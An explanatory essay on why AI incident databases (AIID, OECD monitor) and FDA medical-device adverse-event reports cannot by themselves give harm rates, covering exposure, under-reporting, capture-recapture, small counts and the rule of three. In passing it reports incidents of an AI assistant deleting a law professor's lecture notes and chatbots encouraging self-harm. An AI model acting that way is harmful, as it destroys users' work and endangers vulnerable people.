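# AI incident counts and missing usage data: what the FDA's adverse-event reports teach

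## What do AI incident counts and FDA device reports record?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Several public databases collect these events, mostly from the news, and their totals are rising. The AI Incident Database (AIID), an edited collection that opened in 2020, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly figure stayed under 100 until 2022.

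A 55% rise in one year could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that people use them more, or that journalists and volunteers now catch more of what goes wrong. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, TIME). The count alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has had the same difficulty for decades. It receives over two million reports a year of suspected device-related deaths, injuries and malfunctions. It warns that these reports alone cannot show how often devices cause harm, in part because it doesn't know how often people use them. How far this lesson applies to AI depends on what the records contain and what "risk" means.

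### Counts, rates and exposure

Suppose a town's hospital treats 40 injured cyclists one year and 60 the next. Those injuries are the *total harm* in each year. Suppose also that the town has built new bike lanes, and that its cyclists rode 2 million kilometres in the first year and 4 million in the second. The kilometres are the *exposure*, the amount of opportunity for harm. Once someone has measured the exposure, it can serve as a *denominator*, the number by which one divides the harms to get a *harm rate*:

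- Year one: 40 injuries ÷ 2 million km = 20 injuries per million km
- Year two: 60 injuries ÷ 4 million km = 15 injuries per million km

Total harm rose by half while the harm rate fell by a quarter. Someone with only the hospital's figures would know that total harm had risen but couldn't tell that the rate had fallen.

The rate also depends on the denominator. If the town's population stayed the same, injuries per resident rose by half even as injuries per kilometre fell. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. Airlines conventionally measure deaths per passenger mile, and the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* reports an 81-fold fall since 1970 by that measure. AI has no single equivalent. Miles make sense for a driverless car, conversations for a chatbot, and decisions for a system that screens job applicants.

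The hospital's list also leaves out cyclists who treat a sprained wrist at home. The *reporting probability* is the share of real harms that gets recorded. If in the second year the hospital started asking every patient about bicycles, the count could rise without any increase in crashes.

### Three meanings of "risk"

People who argue about whether AI is getting riskier often have different quantities in mind.

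One is **harm per use**, the chance that a given trip, scan or conversation results in harm. Patients and passengers want to know this harm rate, and calculating it requires a denominator.

Another is **total harm to society**, which a health service or a legislature has to deal with. Measuring it doesn't require a denominator, but it does require a nearly complete count or a decent estimate of the reporting probability. A technology can become safer per use and still do more harm overall, as the bicycles did, because more people use it.

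A list of small harms, whether long or short, may also be a poor guide to **the chance of a rare disaster**. A system with a small but real chance of catastrophic failure can have a clean record until it fails. Near misses help somewhat, which is why aviation databases include them. In aviation, a cockpit fire that the crew puts out in time is an "incident", but it becomes an "accident" if it burns someone. However, near misses are informative only about disasters that would happen in a similar way.

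A raw count comes closest to measuring total harm. It is a worse measure of harm per use, and how much we can learn from it about disasters depends on the kind of disaster.

### The FDA's device reports

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Each entry is an *adverse event report*, a notice that a device may have caused or contributed to harm, or that it malfunctioned. MAUDE is a form of *passive surveillance*, meaning the FDA waits for others to send reports rather than tracking what happens to a defined group of patients.

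Some of those others have a legal duty to report. The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page sets out who owes what:

- Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA.
- Importers must report deaths and serious injuries to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and malfunctions to the manufacturer only.
- Hospitals, nursing homes and other "user facilities" must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer. Serious injuries go to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the facility doesn't know who made the device.

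Doctors, patients and members of the public may report but don't have to. Manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports, according to the trade publication Regulatory Focus. They normally have 30 days to report an event after learning of it, or five working days for certain high-risk events.

A manufacturer must file a report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction, even one that hurt nobody, if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to either. Malfunction is one of the three main event types in MAUDE, along with death and injury.

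The number of reports can also differ from the number of events. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient each report the same event, MAUDE gets four records of it, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files* page. A single report can also cover many events, because the FDA lets some manufacturers file summary reports. The FDA's files hold about 304,000 device records for 2010 and 2.89 million for 2025, more than nine times as many. This growth could have the same competing explanations as the AIID's.

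### Has MAUDE moved?

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to replace seven databases that together took in about six million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, devices, foods and other products. The FDA said it would replace MAUDE in May 2026.

The evidence on whether this happened is mixed. Chen (2026), an industry consultant, wrote in early June that the historical MAUDE data had migrated to AEMS. But the FDA still described the move as upcoming on its download page when the 2026 file held 1.4 million device records. That is about half of the 2025 total, which suggests the page still said this around the middle of the year, after the deadline. In August, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) used July reports from MAUDE and described the database as updated monthly. Most likely, the FDA put at least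 some device reports into AEMS and kept MAUDE running alongside it, in which case the replacement was not complete by late summer.

The FDA's new system, AEMS, changes access to reports but does little to help anyone calculate rates. The duty to report stays the same, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Adverse Events Centralized*. MAUDE holds the last ten years of reports and has no charting tools, whereas the firm expects AEMS to offer device reports back to 1986 and to draw graphs on request. It also expects more people to misread the reports. A tool that plots reports by product in seconds makes the forbidden comparison between products easier, and the FDA's announcement adds no figures on how often people use them.

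### The AI Incident Database

Nobody has a legal duty to report to the AIID. Members of the public submit cases, mostly news stories, and human editors decide which ones qualify. The editors merge stories about the same event into a single numbered incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the short definition of an incident: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated."

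Because an incident must be an "event", McGregor and his co-authors exclude a story about China developing an AI "prosecutor", since no harm had happened yet, and a finding that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, since nobody had exploited the weakness. The database files such risks separately, as "issues". The word "alleged" broadens the definition. In most hard cases the editors' decision depends on whether someone is alleging that the event meets the criteria, much as the FDA's threshold depends on suspicion.

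One incident can affect a single person or thousands. The incidents that the editors added in mid-2026 include a deepfake investment scam that reportedly cost a father in Somerset £140,000, and a moderation error in which the chat platform Discord's automated system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users. Each adds one to the count. McGregor and his co-authors also introduced the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one, because they expected some AI systems to produce incidents in large numbers. The total of numbered incidents is therefore closer to a count of distinct stories than of people harmed.

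The newest figures count incidents by the date they were added to the database. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the editors added 148 incidents in the three months to the end of July 2026, reaching number 1618. In an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2025) began August 2025 with number 1153, so the editors added 466 entries in twelve months. Those entries include old cases that the editors had only just got to, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, so comparing the 466 with the 362 for 2025 doesn't show another steep rise. Adding old cases also changes the totals for past years, and Stanford HAI cautions that its yearly figures may not match the database's current ones for this reason.

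### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is compiled mostly by software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 of the events each day involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of the articles in an event get a different label from the event itself, the event's label changes. A final step merges duplicates.

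The OECD defines an *incident* as an event that directly or indirectly causes actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Unlike the OECD, the AIID counts near misses as incidents, but it does not count risks that have yet to produce an event.

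The difference between incidents and hazards matters because the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) combines them in its headline total, which was about 18,935 in November 2026. Recent hazards include a German official's forecast that the country could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. In neither case did an AI system hurt anyone. The incidents vary just as widely, from fraud with real victims to an AI assistant deleting lecture notes that a law professor later got back.

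AIM's monthly rate is easier to establish than its yearly total. Counting only incidents, Stanford HAI found a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, which would come to about 3,900 a year. The numbers are far higher with hazards included. The OECD total stood at about 17,048 when the newest entry dated from 16 September 2026, up nearly 1,900 in eight weeks, or about 34 a day. Some of that growth may be old material, because the OECD has also been relabelling entries from before November 2024.

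For recent periods, the OECD's AIM has thousands of entries a year, while the other database has hundreds. The gap comes from how each project finds, defines and merges its cases, not from a difference in how much harm AI did. Both depend on what news outlets choose to cover. The OECD is fairly open about this and calls AIM a "media discourse monitor".

The OECD does offer one denominator, plotting incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news events. It notes that this share has fallen even as incidents seem to get more media attention, though OECD researchers described the share as stable in a conference talk about the system. The share measures how much of AI news coverage is about incidents and hazards. It would equal a harm rate only if the volume of AI news tracked the use of AI and journalists' interest in stories about harm never changed.

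### Two versions of the claim

When someone objects that incident counts "don't measure risk", the objection can be strong or weak.

The strong form is that counts carry no information about risk, in any of its three senses. Someone who believes this should not change their mind about AI at all on learning that the AIID went from 233 incidents to 362, or even if it had gone to 36,000.

The weak form of the argument is that AI incident counts alone cannot give a harm rate, show whether that rate is rising or falling, or rank products. The FDA rules out the same three uses for device reports in its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

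The strong form is much easier to refute, because one case in which a count rightly changes an estimate of total harm, or of the chance of disaster, would be enough. Refuting the weak form would require deriving a rate from counts with no information about exposure. The bicycle example suggests why that is so hard, since the same 60 injuries are consistent with a town getting safer or more dangerous.

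The weak form also depends heavily on the word "alone". If incidents involving a product rise tenfold in a year when its use at most doubled, and there is good reason to think that reporting habits hardly changed, then the harm rate has almost certainly risen. But that conclusion requires at least a rough upper limit on the denominator and an assumption about reporting, in addition to the incident count.

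## What can make a count of incidents rise besides greater risk?

A count of incidents can rise because of more use, more harm per use or fuller reporting, and these three factors multiply:

**N = E × r × p**

N is the number of reports, E is the exposure, r is the harm rate, and p is the probability that a harm is reported. E times r is therefore the total number of harms. For now, we assume in the formula that each report corresponds to exactly one real harm.

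*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both attribute the difficulty of interpreting AI incident counts to these three factors. The two research teams overlap, and both include McGregor.

### One count, three unknowns

Suppose that in year one people use a chatbot 100 million times, that it causes 10 harms per million uses, and that 2% of the harms reach a database. That makes 1,000 harms and 20 reports. In year two the database receives 40 reports. Any of these stories would explain it:

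| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Year two, if use doubles | 200 million | 10 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Year two, if the harm rate doubles | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Year two, if reporting doubles | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Year two, if all three change | 300 million | 5 | 1,500 | 2.67% | 40 |

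In the last row, the count doubles while the harm rate halves. A regulator who sees only the counts of 20 and 40 can't tell these years apart, although they need quite different responses. Something has probably gone wrong with the product if the harm rate doubled, but users are no worse off if only reporting doubled.

The same relationship holds for growth:

**N₂/N₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (r₂/r₁) × (p₂/p₁)**

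For the last row, the product is 3 × 0.5 × 1.33 ≈ 2. When the changes are small, adding the percentages gives roughly the change in the count. If use grows 5%, the harm rate falls 2% and reporting rises 3%, the count grows by about 6%.

The AIID's count for 2025 was 1.55 times its count for 2024. If the use of AI doubled, r × p fell by 22%. If use grew by 20%, r × p rose by 29%. In either case, we can't tell how much of the change came from the harm rate and how much from reporting.

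Statistical methods can't separate changes in the number of incidents from changes in reporting without better data. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) presents a model for estimating true numbers from incomplete counts and applies it to tuberculosis in Brazil. The model can include other variables, such as local conditions, but the counts alone aren't enough to determine whether a variable affects how many people fall ill or how many cases doctors record.

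AI researchers face the same ambiguity when they try to correct for media attention. Abraham and colleagues adjust their count of deepfake incidents using Google searches for "deepfake". This adjustment makes sense if attention mainly affects reporting. But people may also search more because deepfakes are hurting more people, and then the adjustment removes some of the real increase along with the distortion.

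*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) shows that, without outside knowledge, an analyst can get an infinite expected number of true events. This happens if the analyst treats every reporting probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely and uses a standard "uninformative" assumption about the underlying rate. If the reporting probability were very close to zero, even a few reports would imply an enormous number of events, and the reports alone can't rule that out. The usual remedies are to find some data that don't suffer from under-reporting or to bring in outside evidence about how often people report.

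### What usage data adds

Now suppose the chatbot's maker publishes its usage figures. With 20 reports from 100 million uses, we know that r × p = 0.2 per million. This is real progress, but it removes only one of the three unknowns:

- If 10% of harms reach the database, there were 200 harms, or 2 per million uses.
- If 1% of harms reach it, there were 2,000 harms, or 20 per million uses.

If the share of incidents that get reported is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is the harm rate, however precisely the company counts its users. Even for drug side effects, which doctors and regulators have studied for decades, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites only a range for the share reported, 5% to 10%, from 2006.

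Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of steps that a harm must pass before it is counted, which is a reason to expect p to be both low and unstable for AI. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass that record on. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of the cases survive each of these six steps, only 1.6% get through them all. If the share at every step then rises from 50% to 56%, a change that would look small at any single step, the count almost doubles.

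What about the raw ratio, 0.2 per million? It is the harm rate we would get if every harm reached the database. Since some don't, the true rate should be higher, which makes the raw ratio a floor. A floor can be useful. If a company had promised fewer than 0.1 harms per million uses, 20 reports would be enough to show that it had broken the promise. However, the floor is only guaranteed under three conditions:

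- The list has no duplicates. If the 20 reports describe 5 events, the ratio drops to 0.05 per million.
- The list has no false attributions, meaning cases where AI didn't in fact cause the harm.
- The usage figure isn't too low. If people actually used the chatbot 400 million times, the ratio is again 0.05 per million.

AI databases don't reliably meet the conditions on duplicates and attributions. The OECD adds articles to an event in AIM for four days and warns that later articles will likely become a separate event. A long-running scandal can therefore produce several entries.

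Worse problems arise when one entry covers many people. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries and two harms for 2024, and 12 entries and between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for 2025. Almost all of the increase in harms came from two entries that each covered many people. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A user can have such thoughts without a chatbot responding badly to them, so these numbers are a poor basis for a minimum estimate of harms.

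Mengesha and colleagues still think that a database with some overcounting gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many harms go unreported. If the usage figure is accurate, the raw ratio won't exceed the true rate as long as duplicates and false cases don't outnumber the real harms the database missed. A database that missed 98% of real harms could therefore contain many bad entries and still give a lower bound. But this argument requires an estimate of p, the share of harms that get reported, which we don't know. I would trust it more for diffuse harms that rarely make the news than for fatal crashes, where the missing share is probably small.

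### When a trend survives incomplete reporting

Under-reporting distorts trends less than levels. If 2% of harms reach the database in both years, then p₂/p₁ = 1 and drops out of the growth formula. The count then changes in proportion to total harm, and dividing each year's count by that year's exposure gives the true relative change in the harm rate, even if nobody knows the reporting rate.

The CDC, the US public-health agency, defines a surveillance system's "sensitivity" as the share of cases it detects. According to its guidelines, a system with low sensitivity can still be useful for monitoring trends as long as the sensitivity stays "reasonably constant over time". The guidelines also list things that change sensitivity, including heightened awareness, new diagnostic tests and new surveillance methods.

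News coverage can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients on the antidepressant venlafaxine to a new generic version. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side-effect reports that followed. There were 6 a month before any news coverage, and an average of 79 a month, about 13 times as many, over four months in which television news ran stories about patients' complaints. The number of people taking the drug can't have grown nearly that much.

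MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel worse or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. If they are right, the coverage led more patients to blame the drug wrongly and also made patients more willing to report. Some of the new reports may also have described real reactions that patients hadn't reported before, and the monthly totals don't separate these from the false attributions.

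Changes in reporting rules and counting methods can also raise a count. Reports of drug reactions in the European Union's database have grown, and according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the growth seems to come mainly from consumers reporting non-serious reactions after a change in the law. The OECD switched AIM from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024. Until it finishes relabelling the older entries, any difference between counts from before and after the switch may partly reflect the change in software.

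For AI, it isn't clear whether p is rising or falling. Atherton's point about media scrutiny suggests that it is rising. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, also says that public attention pushes AIID reports up, but adds that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. It suggests that this growing under-reporting "heavily dominates". If so, total harm has risen faster than the count. Both this view and the opposite one are suspicions rather than measurements.

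Comparing a news-based list with a more complete one can test whether p is stable. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AIID's driverless-car incidents from 2019 to early 2025. They found 0 to 22 collisions a month in the state's records and 0 to 4 incidents in the AIID. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised it to 0.20 at best, which was not statistically significant.

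This is fairly strong evidence against reading monthly changes in the AIID as changes in the number of crashes, but weaker evidence about yearly trends. The AIID series also included some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, so the lists didn't cover quite the same events. With at most four incidents a month, the monthly counts would vary by chance even if the database's coverage were perfectly steady.

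Where nobody can show that p is stable, we can still calculate how much it would have to change to overturn a conclusion. If incidents rise tenfold while use doubles, as in the earlier example, reporting would have to become five times as likely to explain the rest. That would be surprising for reports that companies must file by law under unchanged rules, but the New Zealand case suggests it wouldn't be for reports that depend on news coverage.

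### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, estimates p from the lists themselves. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, tag them and put them back. If half of a later catch has tags, the first catch probably included about half the fish. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that the method also works for lists of patients, with a name on a list serving as the tag.

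Suppose list A has 100 incidents, list B has 80, and 40 are on both. List A contains half of B's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there must be about 200:

**Estimated total = (A × B) ÷ overlap = (100 × 80) ÷ 40 = 200**

Together the lists contain 140 different incidents, so they missed about 60. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's formula, a slightly adjusted version that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 101 × 81 ÷ 41 − 1, or about 199 incidents in total.

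The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that A's share of B's incidents equals A's share of all incidents. That requires the lists to be independent, so that being on one doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. If being on one list makes an incident more likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out. The opposite dependence makes the estimate too high. With only two lists, there is no direct way to test for either, a problem that *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* raises about Norwegian records of deaths at work.

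The AIID and AIM are not independent, because both draw on the news. So does a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and journalists cover 200 of them. Two databases each pick up a random half of the covered incidents, so each has 100, with about 50 in common. The formula then gives 100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200.

Suppose 1,000 incidents occur, 200 of them make the news, and two databases each list 100 of those 200. If 50 incidents appear in both, the overlap gives an estimate of 200 incidents in total. That is a good estimate of how many made the news, but the overlap contains no information about the other 800, which had no chance of entering either database. Each database therefore seems to catch half of all incidents when it catches a tenth. In practice the estimate would probably be even lower, because the biggest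 stories tend to reach both databases. With an overlap of 80, it falls to 125.

The French review recommends using at least three lists, because a third makes it possible to check how the others depend on each other. Adding the AIAAIC Repository wouldn't solve this problem, because its incidents also come from the news. A list from another source, such as hospital records, insurance claims or a company's own logs, would help much more.

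Researchers would also have to match incidents correctly. If they missed 10 of the 40 matches in the first example because the databases described the same event differently, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267. Shared news sources lower the estimate, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Small counts

Even with perfect reporting and a known exposure, chance makes small counts unreliable. Suppose a system has 4 incidents in a year. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. The table in *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* then gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 10.24 for the long-run average, so 4 incidents are compatible with an average of about one a year or about ten.

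The interval narrows slowly relative to the count as the count grows. For 20 reports it runs from 12.2 to 30.9, so in the chatbot example chance alone puts the raw ratio anywhere between about 0.12 and 0.31 per million. This uncertainty is much smaller than the tenfold uncertainty from not knowing p.

Narrow questions about AI harm often produce very small counts. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for chatbot self-harm cases in the US, they got 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, there would still be a 5 in 16 chance that at least three of the four cases fell in 2025. The cleaned numbers are therefore consistent with either a large increase or no increase.

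### Zero counts and rare disasters

A count of zero also puts an upper limit on the risk. Suppose an event has probability r on each of n independent occasions. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So if it hasn't happened in n occasions, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. It works well when n is above 30. A surgeon with no complications in 300 operations can rule out a complication rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%.

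Some side effects turn up only in reports after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says official guidance advises companies to estimate the frequency of such an effect by applying the rule of three to the earlier trials in which nobody had it, rather than by using the reports. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, but the guidance accepts that to avoid rates based on an unknown p.

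The rule assumes that we would have heard about the event if it had happened. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city with no reported burglaries, which is reassuring if 99% of residents answered the question but much less so if 10% did. If only a fraction p of harms is reported, the upper limit becomes 3/(n × p), where n is the number of uses. For 100 million chatbot uses and no reports, the limit is 0.03 harms per million uses if every harm reaches the database, but 1.5 per million if only 2% do.

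For a true disaster, p is less of a worry, because everyone would notice. But a clean record rules out little. After ten years without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the yearly chance of one is still about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, but ten years is too few for it to be accurate.) Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 disaster-free years.

Counting conversations instead of years does little to rule out future disasters, even for a popular chatbot with billions of conversations. Zero disasters in a billion conversations is still consistent with an average of up to three in the next billion. The limit per conversation looks tiny only because there are so many conversations. If use grows tenfold, the same limit allows thirty. These figures hold only if the next conversations are like the last billion and a single flaw can't affect millions of them at once. A new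 model with new abilities makes both conditions less likely to hold.

The upper limit is the highest risk that the record doesn't rule out, and the true risk may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using such limits as cautious estimates when making decisions. Suppose a new safety valve has worked in all 30 of its tests, while the old one fails 5% of the time. Someone who took the new valve's upper limit of 10% as its failure rate would keep the old valve, even if engineers had excellent reasons to think the new one was better. The paper advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", which means starting with an estimate based on everything already known about the event, then adjusting that estimate for the absence of incidents. For rare AI disasters, most of the estimate will have to come from other knowledge, such as tests,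 near misses and an understanding of how a system could fail.

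## Why can the FDA's device reports not give rates of harm?

The FDA gives four reasons why its device reports alone can't show how common a harm is or what caused it. People don't report every event, some reports contain errors, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the FDA doesn't know how often people use each device.

In the formula N = E × r × p, N is the number of reports, E is the exposure, r is the rate of harm, and p is the probability that a harm is reported. We can't calculate r because E is missing from the usage data and under-reporting leaves p unknown. N is also affected by errors and unverified causes, and includes events that the device had nothing to do with. The FDA once tried to fill the gap in usage data by law.

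### How many events go unreported?

In 1985 and early 1986, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked hospitals about their device problems from 1984. According to a later summary in GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), fewer than 1% of those problems had reached the FDA, and the more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it.

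GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that hospitals had noticed most of the problems. But hospitals often didn't tell anyone else about them. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1987), testimony about ten types of device, said that hospital staff told manufacturers about only 51% of the problems with defective equipment. So manufacturers probably knew of far more problems than the FDA did.

The 1% figure doesn't carry over to today's reports, because manufacturers had no legal duty to report until December 1984. Even after that, only about 25% of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989). GAO couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the rule and how many had nothing to report.

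Recalls provide a separate check on reporting, since a company that recalls a device has found something wrong with it. GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* found that almost half of the recalls in the most serious class had no associated device report. This suggests that some events go unreported but doesn't prove it, because some companies may have caught a defect before it caused any event.

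In 1990 Congress extended the duty to report to hospitals and other facilities. GAO compared the facilities' death reports with the manufacturers' for fiscal years 1992 to 1995, and found about 5,000 deaths that the FDA had learned of from manufacturers but not from facilities. The comparison can't reveal deaths that neither reported. Estimating those from the overlap between the two lists, a method called capture-recapture, would be unreliable because the lists aren't independent. Facilities are supposed to notify manufacturers as well as the FDA.

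Endovascular Technologies pleaded guilty in 2003 to failing to submit reports to the FDA. It had reported 172 malfunctions between 1999 and 2001 and withheld 2,600 other incidents, including 12 deaths, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Safe Medical Devices for Children* (2006). The FDA had therefore received about 6% of the incidents the company knew about. We know how much the company left out because its employees told the FDA in an anonymous letter. A company that committed crimes is not typical, but nobody could have calculated the 6% from the reports alone.

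There is no good current estimate of p for devices. According to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*, the health department's inspector general found that the FDA received twice as many device reports in 2007 as in 2003, but the inspector general did not calculate the extent of under-reporting.

### Late and misfiled reports

Many reports arrive after the 30-day deadline. BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a US study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. About 71% were on time and 14% were late, including 9% that took more than six months. The remaining 15% had missing or invalid dates. The press release's total of over 1.2 million late reports seems to combine about 600,000 that were known to be late with about 685,000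 with unusable dates.

Late reports delay warnings and distort trends. More than half of them came from three manufacturers. If one of those companies clears a backlog, a chart of reports by the date they arrived will show a surge, even if its devices are failing no more often than before.

Other reports end up in the wrong category. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) estimated that reporters had filed about 31,600 reports of patient deaths, or 17% of all such reports, as injuries, malfunctions or something else. The estimate came from using software to search MAUDE for phrases such as "patient expired", then reading samples of the matching reports. Misfiling deaths affects safety directly, because deaths are the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report.

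The FDA objected that a report doesn't belong in the death category just because it contains a word like "death", according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The category is for deaths in which the device may have played a part or whose cause is unknown, while the researchers counted reports in which the patient had died, so their 17% may include some reports that were filed correctly. But if the FDA is right, the number of "deaths" in MAUDE depends heavily on what the people filing reports believe about the cause, and the FDA says it hasn't verified those beliefs.

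### Reports that the public couldn't see

Until 2019, the public database also lacked millions of reports that the FDA had. To save time, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting Program let makers of certain devices send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told reporters that many reports were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". By 2004, summary reports made up nearly 98,000 of the roughly 152,000 reports the FDA received, according to the Institute of Medicine.

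KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* brought the program to wide attention in 2019. Douglas Kwazneski, a doctor in the story, had seen a surgical stapler lock up during an operation and found nothing about the problem in the public database. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions were added to the public database and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports to the hidden one, so the public could see less than 1% of that year's stapler reports.

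The FDA formally ended the program that June and published the old data. It had granted 108 exemptions since 1997, according to *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* by Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre. MedTech Dive put the number of reports at more than six million, and KFF Health News put it at 5.7 million.

When an exemption ends, the jump in public reports can also look like a safety crisis. Medtronic, a large manufacturer, publicly reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. It had lost its exemption by then, so the increase is not evidence that the staples got worse.

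Summary reports still exist, but they are now public, and MAUDE has a field for the number of events each one covers. Anyone who counts entries instead of adding up that field can badly undercount events. For example, makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file one "injury" report with a spreadsheet of up to 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits.

### When the FDA asked for denominators

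In December 1995 the FDA issued a rule that would have supplied some of the missing data on device use. Manufacturers would have had to file a "baseline report" the first time they reported an event involving a device model, and update it every year. The report would have included how many devices the company distributed each year, how it calculated that number, and how long it expected a device to last.

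Companies had objected to an earlier proposal that they analyse trends in their own reports, and the FDA agreed to drop it. But in its reply, in *Medical Devices; Medical Device User Facility and Manufacturer Reporting, Certification and Registration* (1995), the FDA defended collecting usage numbers. It said it had struggled to judge the significance of many device failures because the reports didn't include how many similar devices were in use. "An understanding of device failure rates is essential", it wrote, for deciding how much risk a device poses and what to do about it.

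Manufacturers never had to supply the distribution numbers. After the rule came out, FDA staff met industry representatives to discuss their concerns, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*. On 31 July 1996, the day the new reporting rules took effect, the FDA suspended the two questions about distribution. It explained in *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting; Baseline Reports* (2008) that people had questioned whether companies could feasibly obtain the information and whether it would be useful. In *Highlights of 1996 CDRH Accomplishments* (1997), the FDA's device centre listed the suspension of "baseline denominator reporting" and an open workshop on whether such reporting was useful.

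Twelve years later, in 2008, the FDA dropped the whole baseline report, partly because of the suspension. Without the distribution numbers, most of the report duplicated the individual event reports, and the FDA had since added the last missing items to its standard form. It ended the requirement to spare manufacturers unnecessary work and said it expected no significant objections, but it did not revisit whether it needed failure rates.

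Even if the rule had been in force, the FDA would have had no denominator for a device with no event reports, because such a device needed no baseline report. The FDA therefore couldn't have used the rule of three to distinguish a device with a million safe uses from one that hardly anyone had bought.

### Were the objections right?

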